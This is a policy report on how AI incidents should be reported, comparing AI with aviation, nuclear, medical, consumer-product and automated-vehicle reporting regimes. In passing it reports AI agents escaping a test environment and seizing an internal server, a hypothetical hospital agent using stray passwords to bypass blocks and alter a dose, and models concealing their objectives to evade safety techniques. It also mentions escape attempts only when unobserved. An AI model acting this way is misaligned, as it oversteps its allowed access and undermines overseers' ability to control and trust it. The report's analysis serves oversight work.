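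These two messages are compatible, because an attacker can store encrypted data now and read it later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already doing this. A secret that must be kept for ten years may therefore need stronger encryption today, even if nobody can yet break the encryption now in use.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end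 of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. They know more about the weaknesses than most organisations do, so their haste is some evidence that the weaknesses are serious. They may also be moving sooner because young technology companies can replace their software faster than a national health service can.

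#### Was the partial disclosure a good idea?

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that official silence left people to rely on hints. Prince advised them to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on today's web, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

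There is a good case for withholding the methods, since an attacker could use them and most defenders do not need them. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Attackers would learn from the names where to look, but experts were already making informed guesses about them, and an organisation with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first.

Soghoian also questions the government's role, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian offers no evidence that the agency already knew about these weaknesses, and says that only people with access to classified information could tell. Still, a developer that reports a flaw only to an intelligence agency relies on it to put repair ahead of spying. In this case the warning reached the public, though without the details.

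### Risk factors in a share offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a document describing the main risks of the investment. Anthropic filed its own on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

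Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims might then go unpaid even if a court found the company responsible.

This warning is about how large a loss could be, and it does not mean that Anthropic thinks such a loss is likely. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from claims that it hid something, so they tend to list remote dangers alongside probable ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers lack the data they need to set prices, namely how often AI losses occur and how severe they are. It recommends a federal incident database to supply that data, and government support for catastrophic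 losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

The filing's statements about the present are more useful as evidence. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A regulator could ask for the records behind these statements.

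The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, has not confirmed any of this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC's purpose is to protect investors, so a company must disclose a danger to the public in the filing only if it could also hurt the business.

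### Do disclosure duties reward companies for assessing less?

The main objection to these rules is that a company can avoid disclosing bad news by not looking for it. If the maker of the hospital agent had never tested it on blocked tasks, the company would not have found the password problem it disclosed in its system card. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, when only the assessment triggers a duty to report and the law sets no minimum for it.

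California's rule on internal use requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarise. The company's safety framework offers some protection, because it must describe how the company assesses these risks and the company must follow it, but the company decides how demanding that process is.

The law could set a minimum by requiring every large developer to test for certain dangers, such as hacking ability and deception, and report the results whatever they are. Skipping a test would then be a violation. But a fixed list of tests would soon become outdated, and developers might do only what was on it. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to update reporting rules, which would help keep the list current but wouldn't stop developers from doing only the minimum.

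The other reply is to require reports on a regular schedule. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that this saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Regular reports would also cover models that a company never releases. But California's internal-use summaries are already periodic, and a schedule alone does not prevent an empty report. To prevent that, the company would have to state which models it had used, which tests it had run on them and which tests it had left out. An official could then ask why a powerful model had gone three months without a test for deception.

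Even together, these measures would not make a company search harder than the law requires. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that the company that finds the most problems does not suffer the most for it. But customers could not tell from those reports which company's model had the problem.

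## How does reporting work in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other hazardous industries?

Like AI developers, companies in other hazardous industries have had little to gain from reporting bad news. The table sets out the main US reporting systems in those industries.

| System | What triggers a report | Who files it | Deadline | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, mandatory | An accident or a listed serious incident | Aircraft operator | Immediate notice; written report within 10 days of an accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Independent investigation and recommendations |
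| Aviation, voluntary | Anything a reporter thinks unsafe | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | None | NASA | Anonymised alerts and a public database |
| Nuclear power | An emergency, or the loss of certain safety functions | Plant operator | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report within 60 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Inspection, publication and a risk calculation |
| Drugs and medical devices | Serious unexpected drug reactions; deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving devices | Manufacturers; hospitals for some device harms | 15 days for drugs; usually 30 for device makers | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Search for patterns, then warnings or recalls |
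| Consumer products | Information suggesting a dangerous defect | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | 24 hours | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Recall, or a penalty for reporting late |
| Chemicals | Information suggesting a substantial risk | Makers, processors and distributors | 30 days | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Review, and sometimes restrictions |
| Automated vehicles | A crash with the automated system in use shortly before impact | Manufacturer or operator | 1 day for serious crashes until June 2025, then 5 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Investigation or recall |

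### Aviation's voluntary reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the United incident, "shared within company only", among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

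NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. Most of the analysts are former pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clear up details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, put the most useful reports in a public database and destroy the originals. The FAA also waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reports them promptly.

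When a report describes a danger that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it cannot order them to fix it. In 2023, after one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. By then the total had passed two million, and NASA had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. A system like this therefore needs staff who can find the few reports that warrant an alert.

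The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The FAA warns that the reports cover only some events, because some people have never heard of the system or don't think an event is serious enough to report. Memory is also unreliable. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

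Reporting systems can capture most events of a narrow, visible kind. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's database. One central system supplied most of those reports, but at least ten others contributed.

The number of crashes the voluntary system has prevented is much harder to estimate. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since 1976, but airlines also gained better engines, simulators and collision-warning equipment in that time, so the decline may not be due to reporting. The stronger evidence comes from particular repairs, such as the repainted X.

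### Mandatory notice and the NTSB

Serious events go through a separate channel. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the online text of the federal rule, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or any of a list of serious incidents. The list includes:

- a failure of the flight controls
- a fire in flight
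- the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on the wrong runway.

Several of the listed events are near misses. An airline only has to check whether an event is on the list, whereas a developer under California's clause on deceptive models must decide whether an event "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the recordings and all internal documents about the event until the NTSB releases them. It must file a written report within ten days of an accident. For a listed incident that was not an accident, it files one only if the NTSB asks.

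The NTSB is an independent federal agency that Congress charged with finding the probable cause of every civil aviation accident, as its chairwoman explains in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It issues recommendations but cannot regulate or fine anyone. It lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim find that this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they get access to the information. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that airlines, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

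The collision that Homendy described to Congress is a good test of that argument. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on available data and earlier recommendations. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines, so without the NTSB it would have been investigating itself.

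The collision also shows that reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. According to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), investigators found thousands of earlier occasions when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come too close to each other near the airport. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither.

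The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, but it cannot make the FAA comply. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported in September that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have to report many events long before anyone is in danger. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an example from 2024, when the operator of a Connecticut plant notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment had been out of service for eight hours. A secondary containment is an outer barrier that helps keep radioactive material from escaping, and none had escaped.

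The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required nuclear plant operators to report a declared emergency within an hour and lesser events within four or eight hours. The written report that follows must describe the cause, the significance for safety, the corrective action and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC receives a few hundred of these reports a year and publishes them.

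NRC analysts then calculate how close the more serious events came to disaster. They use a mathematical model of the plant to estimate the probability that its remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the reactor core suffer damage. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling and has two independent backups, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The probability that both fail is

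1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as an accident precursor if the chance that it would lead to core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000. These probabilities are hard to calculate because backup systems are rarely independent, and a single flood might disable two of them.

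The method measures near misses and harmless faults on the same scale, so the NRC can decide which reports deserve attention. It depends on engineers knowing how a plant's parts fail and how often.

NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating plant, which makes it difficult to hide an event, but we can't infer from their presence how many events go unreported. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, but reporting may not be the cause, because the industry also overhauled its training, control rooms and maintenance after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

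### Drugs and medical devices

A drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days about a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, so they have to report some near misses. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are mandatory reports from manufacturers.

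The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year about drugs and more than two million about devices. A report doesn't prove that the product caused the harm, since people who take medicines are often ill already. Staff look for a reaction that is reported with one product more often than expected, and researchers then run a study to test whether the product causes it.

Reporting worked well in 1999 with a new vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies. By July, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. This case is better evidence that reporting works than a falling accident rate is, because we can trace each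 step from the reports to the withdrawal.

The system succeeded even though such systems miss most cases. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Fifteen reports were enough because the obstruction was rare and followed soon after vaccination. When a drug causes a heart attack in a 70-year-old, it looks like any other heart attack, so doctors have little reason to suspect the drug, and the regulator may need a large study to detect the problem.

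### Consumer products and chemicals

The rules for consumer products and chemicals come closest to compulsory disclosure of hazards. A company that sells a consumer product must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. If the company is unsure, it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate. Chemical companies must likewise tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk, including unpublished laboratory results. Either rule can require a company to report before anyone is hurt. A comparable rule for AI could have required the maker of the hypothetical hospital agent to report its test results before any hospital bought the agent.

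The weakness is that the company decides whether its information is serious enough to report. In 2018, Peloton began receiving reports of people and objects being pulled under one of its treadmill models. By the time it told the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. In 2023, it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million.

In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies limited penalties if they searched their files for information they should already have reported, and they handed over roughly 10,000 studies and reports. Many of these may have been unimportant, but the number suggests that companies had been interpreting their duty to report very narrowly.

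The CPSC announces around 300 recalls in a typical year, many of them prompted by companies' reports. It estimates the national number of injuries from the records of about 100 hospital emergency departments, which gives it a check that doesn't depend on those reports. Neither the CPSC's recalls nor the EPA's files can show how many injuries the reporting duties prevented, because nobody knows what companies would have fixed without those duties.

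Consumers rarely report product problems to governments. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of people who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency (people could give more than one answer). For AI, the nearest equivalent of the retailer is often the company that runs the app or website the customer was using, and that company may not have trained the model.

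### Automated vehicles and the Cruise crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. In roughly the first ten months, companies filed 130 reports about automated driving systems and 392 about driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance reports, but its cars send crash data back to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers would have missed. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's list of 19 incidents.

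Cruise reported a crash on time but left out the most important fact, that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman near Market and Fifth streets in San Francisco and knocked her into the Cruise car's path, as Local News Matters (2024) reported. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

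*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, gives the federal prosecutors' account. On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but a technical fault kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash but left out the dragging.

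Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, so the regulator had evidence contradicting the written report almost as soon as the report arrived. But Cruise did not correct the report, and the follow-up it filed ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had meant to play the video without explaining what it showed, and that more than 100 people at the company had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators.

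On 24 October the DMV withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without drivers. Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for complying with the reporting order (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). California's utilities regulator imposed a further penalty of $112,500.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, cooperate with investigators and report to prosecutors every year for three years. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise complied. They gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and ensuring that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

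The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing its permission to operate was a far heavier penalty, and was one of the reasons General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, along with others that included the cost.

Regulators could work out what Cruise had left out because they had the video. A regulator with only the written report would have known about the collision but not that the car had then moved with a woman beneath it. California does not require AI developers to send logs with their reports, so a similar omission would be much harder for the state to detect.

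Vague reporting rules make it easier for companies to defend leaving information out. Wei and Heim describe an earlier period when NHTSA's requirements were unclear about which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied.

### What the nine industries have in common

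Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In eight of the nine, reporting goes beyond independent databases, the kind of system the AI industry relied on for years. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which mostly cover severe harm. Systems that collect near misses tend to be voluntary, though the same system often collects both near misses and harmful events. Few of the systems accept reports about violations of people's rights, perhaps because people rather than machines used to commit most of them. The EU's AI Act is therefore unusual in putting rights violations and other severe harm into one definition.

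Most of the industries also collect reports from several groups of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of employee. Reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. But too many separate systems can be a burden. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

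NASA's success with incident reporting seems peculiar to aviation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Aviation had advantages that rail lacked or used less well. The FAA involved the industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes jointly with labour unions.

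The clearest measured effect of reporting rules in this comparison comes from data breaches. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole, according to research Wei and Heim cite. Comparing states gives better evidence that the law caused the drop than a national trend would. However, complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, and states that tightened their laws may have differed in other ways.

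Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting systems. Comparing these industries is useful for showing which arrangements usually go together and where copying an arrangement has failed. It cannot show that reporting systems make an industry safe, because that would require a comparison with similar industries that lack them.

### What transfers poorly to AI

#### Few developers

Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of others could have written it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual test or model could identify the company even without a name. Wei and Heim add that AI companies have almost no unions to help run a confidential scheme. They also say that a close relationship between a regulator and so few companies could let the companies steer the regulator.

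A regulator covering the largest AI developers would need to deal with far fewer companies than the Federal Railroad Administration does, and it could place inspectors inside them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. It would still miss most of the businesses that use the models.

#### Causes that are hard to reproduce

An investigator can examine a broken turbine blade months after a crash. An AI agent, however, may act differently if given the same task again, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The web pages, files and tools the agent used may also have changed. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose an incident form that records the model's version, its level of autonomy and the outside tools it could use. An AI version of aviation's rule on preserving wreckage would have to cover the model itself and the agent's logs.

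Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, if someone has saved both. This can show how often a failure occurs without explaining why. AI also has no equivalent of the NRC's plant model, with known parts and failure rates, so nobody can yet calculate in the same way how close the Hugging Face breach came to something much worse.

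#### Harms spread across many users

Some harms from AI are harder to notice than a plane crash. A person whom a hiring system unfairly rejects sees only their own rejection and can't know about the others. The FDA faces a similar problem when a drug's side effect is also a common illness, but it can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and it knows roughly how many people took it. AI developers hold the equivalent figures but seldom publish them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, also points out that companies adapting a general-purpose model for their own use can unintentionally introduce new risks. Pesticides are probably a closer comparison than aircraft, since the harm can occur far from the manufacturer and many different people each see part of it.

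#### Copies beyond the developer's sight

Every airliner has a registration number and an operator who must report its accidents. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who runs the copies or how users have altered them, and it receives no logs. It could comply with every reporting duty without learning that a copy had caused an accident. The duty would have to fall on whoever was running the copy, but a criminal using one to break into computers would not report it.

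## Which events should be reportable, how soon, and what should follow a report?

Airlines can check a list of events they must report, but AI developers have no comparable list because lawmakers haven't settled what a report is for. A law could require a report when someone is hurt, when someone is nearly hurt, or when a developer learns something alarming about its own model.

### Harm, near misses and surprises

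Rules based on harm give companies the clearest test, because an event that kills fifty people is obvious, but they also produce the least new information. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it doesn't already know. In the hypothetical hospital example, where an agent uses stray passwords to get past blocked tasks, the government would receive the first report only after the overdose.

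A rule that included near misses would also cover the altered dose that the pharmacist caught. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. They can also show which safeguards work. But it is hard to decide what counts as a near miss, because almost any mistake by an agent with access to medical records could have hurt a patient. A workable rule therefore needs a further condition, such as the agent having got past a security control.

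Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on what an event reveals. Developers would report information that was unexpected, pointed to advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. This would cover the hospital agent's test results before anyone bought the agent. It would probably also have covered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, which no state incident law clearly covered. Because the trigger is broad, they would use it only for short reports and keep the narrow definitions in today's laws for more demanding disclosures.

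"Unexpected" is a weak test by itself, because it depends on what the developer expected. A developer that has watched its agents cheat for a year can truthfully say it expected the next case. Arnold and Llerena accept that some kinds of event will become less important to report once people understand them, but they want a regulator with rulemaking power to adjust the scope. That seems safer than letting each developer decide.

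The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, takes a middle position. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. For deceptive models, it keeps California's condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, "loss of control" covers every escape from a test environment, which would include the Hugging Face breach. But the bill doesn't define the term, and a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could shut down.

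Requiring a report for every escape could have a side effect, according to the same analysis. A developer can reduce its reports by training models not to attempt escapes, or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching. An office that judged developers by the number of reports could not tell which had happened.

### A stress test of eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria of this kind pick out the right events. Their criteria decide whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to one country's regulator, but many of the same problems arise. The researchers began with 27 features drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and other industries' rules, and reduced them to eight questions:

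1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the event involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, it goes to the top level without waiting for harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assessors consider them together.
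5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it score at least 4 out of 5 for severity?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems or countries share?

The researchers then applied the questions to ten documented cases, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. They also varied details of each case, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the result would change.

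| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok, xAI's chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in chatbots' training data |
| Alert: other governments should know | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
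| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot in India; reported military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as the espionage, and less well on harm that accumulates. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each might score only 2 or 3 for severity. The case reached the top level only because the fourth question let assessors consider the images together. The same was true of psychological harm. The Moltbook exposure had done little damage, although security researchers had taken 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. Assessors identified it through the near-miss question.

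The severity scores are the least reliable part of the results. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm both passed the severity test, which requires a score of 4, but that neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm on a quantified scale, because the scale had no good descriptions of distress, dependence or loss of dignity. The overall result therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment that the harm was severe, and another team could have judged differently.

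Assessors excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but an early report would be most useful at that stage. They excluded the school shooting at the first question, even though people died, because AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it.

#### Why rules miss events

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to four features of existing rules, including those of the EU and California:

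- They usually wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn whether anyone built one.
- They judge each event separately, so a large number of small harms never adds up to a reportable one.
- They use tests that companies cannot apply to their own data, such as the EU's reference to fundamental rights, or set thresholds so high that moderate harms fall below them.
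- They look for separate events, although some harm is continuous and has no obvious beginning or end.

Older rules offer partial remedies. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, countries must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. An EU law on computer failures requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. It also uses measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

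Gomez and colleagues propose that developers monitor the rate of continuous harm and report abnormal changes. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot normally reinforces a user's delusions in 7 of every 10,000 conversations about mental health, and a regulator sets the limit at 10. A rise to 12 after a model update would trigger a report, although no single conversation would. The method needs shared definitions and a reliable baseline. Developers currently hold most of the data and measure different things, so each would in effect set its own limit.

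The study concludes that better triggers cannot work without agreed definitions of harm and access to the necessary data. Ten cases are enough to expose faults in a rule but not to measure how often it would fail. The researchers also wrote the criteria they tested, and none of the ten cases involved an agent breaking out of its developer's tests.

### Broad and narrow triggers: an invented example

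Broader reporting triggers reveal more problems, but only if someone reads the reports. If an office has six analysts who each have 1,500 hours a year to review reports, it has 9,000 hours in total. At six hours per full review, it can complete 1,500 reviews a year.

In one year, developers notice 6,000 unexpected events. Twenty cause serious harm, 480 are near misses, and 5,500 are other surprises, most of them trivial. A hundred are important, meaning that after a full review the office would warn somebody or demand a repair. They are all 20 harmful events, 40 of the near misses and 40 of the other surprises.

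| What developers must report | Reports received | Full reviews | Important events found | Important events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Serious harm and near misses | 500 | 500 | 60 | 40 |
| Everything unexpected, in full, reviewed in random order | 6,000 | 1,500 | About 25 | About 75 |
| Everything unexpected, in a short notice, with full reports on request | 6,000 notices | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |

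The narrow rule leaves the analysts idle for most of the year and misses 80 important events. Requiring full reports on everything is hardly better, because the analysts can read only a quarter of the reports. They would find about a quarter of the important events and probably leave about 15 of the 20 harmful ones unread.

The figures in the last row depend on two assumptions. The first is that a short notice takes half an hour to read, so reading all 6,000 takes 3,000 hours and leaves time for 1,000 full reviews. The second is that analysts can recognise 80 of the 100 important events from the notices alone. If they recognised fewer than 60, the office would do better with the simpler rule covering harm and near misses. If the number of notices tripled to 18,000, reading them would take all 9,000 hours.

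Much therefore depends on how well people can sort such notices, which is unknown. OpenAI's experience isn't encouraging, since its staff looked into an alert in June and let the test continue. But an office can still search its unread notices when a similar failure occurs later. If nobody had to report the earlier event, there may be no record of it outside the company.

Sidhu and colleagues describe the same trade-off inside companies, where more sensitive monitoring produces more alerts for people to check. Some researchers still favour mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, because harms that look insignificant alone may be severe when added together.

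### A short notice first, a full report later

A two-step system is also the best way to set deadlines. People who could be harmed next need a warning quickly, but finding the cause of an incident takes time. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with stopping an incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask.

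Suppose the maker of the hospital agent hears about the altered dose on a Monday. By Thursday the company could tell officials that the agent used a stored password to change a record, that forty other hospitals have the same setup, and that the company has switched off the agent's ability to edit records. Those facts are enough for a warning, but the company could not yet know why the agent behaves this way or how often it has done so. Requiring the company to give a cause by Thursday would encourage it to guess.

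OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach got the agents' motive wrong, which shows why the second step, the full report, matters. In California, amending a report is optional. A two-step law would have to require companies to file the full report and correct any errors in the first one. Otherwise a company could stop after the notice or leave an error uncorrected as Cruise did.

The early deadline can vary by event. Speed matters most when someone else can still act, for example because an attack is continuing, an agent has stolen passwords that still work, or other customers have the same flaw. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines so that companies can concentrate on repairs. They wrote this in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over an internal server a week before the breach. Early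 notice of the takeover could have been useful, even if a quick report on the breach would have added little.

The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. New York's 72 hours will begin only when a company decides that an incident has occurred. Starting when a company reasonably suspects an incident would produce more false alarms, but the company could easily withdraw a brief report.

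Neither starting point helps if nobody notices the event. An Anthropic model sent its false tip to Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September. The police heard about it in early October and complained of a delay of about two months. Hoefer says the case involves at least three separate clocks. Reports should therefore give the dates of the event, its detection and the warning to those affected, so that officials can see where the delays occurred.

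### What should a report contain?

Arnold and Llerena list the questions that remained after the Hugging Face breach and credit some of them to the researcher Stephen Casper. The table groups the main questions by when a developer could reasonably answer them and compares them with what California requires.

| What an investigator needs to know | Early notice | Full report | California's required report |
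|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Best current account | Timeline based on logs | Date and a short statement |
| Whether the danger continues, and who is exposed | Yes | Updated account | Not required |
| What the agent was told to do, and what pressures it faced | Brief description | Instructions, scoring rules and transcripts | Not required |
| How hard the restrictions were to escape | If known | Design of the test environment and the flaws in it | Not required |
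| How the model differed from the public version | Model and version | Safeguards removed and tools added | Only whether internal use was involved |
| Whether there were earlier warnings | If known | Past alerts, and who saw them | Not required |
| How hard it was to stop the agent | Whether it has stopped | Time and effort needed | Not required |
| What will change before testing resumes | Whether testing has paused | Repairs, and remaining uncertainties | Not required |

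California also asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which helps officials apply the law but doesn't help them understand the failure. The FRONTIER Act would require no more than California does, and would leave anything else a report must contain to regulations that the government might never write.

The answers could change how officials interpret an incident. If developers had told an agent to win by any means and left an easy way around its restrictions, the main lesson might be about the test. If the agent had ordinary instructions and broke through strong restrictions, the same behaviour would be more worrying, because it could happen in ordinary use.

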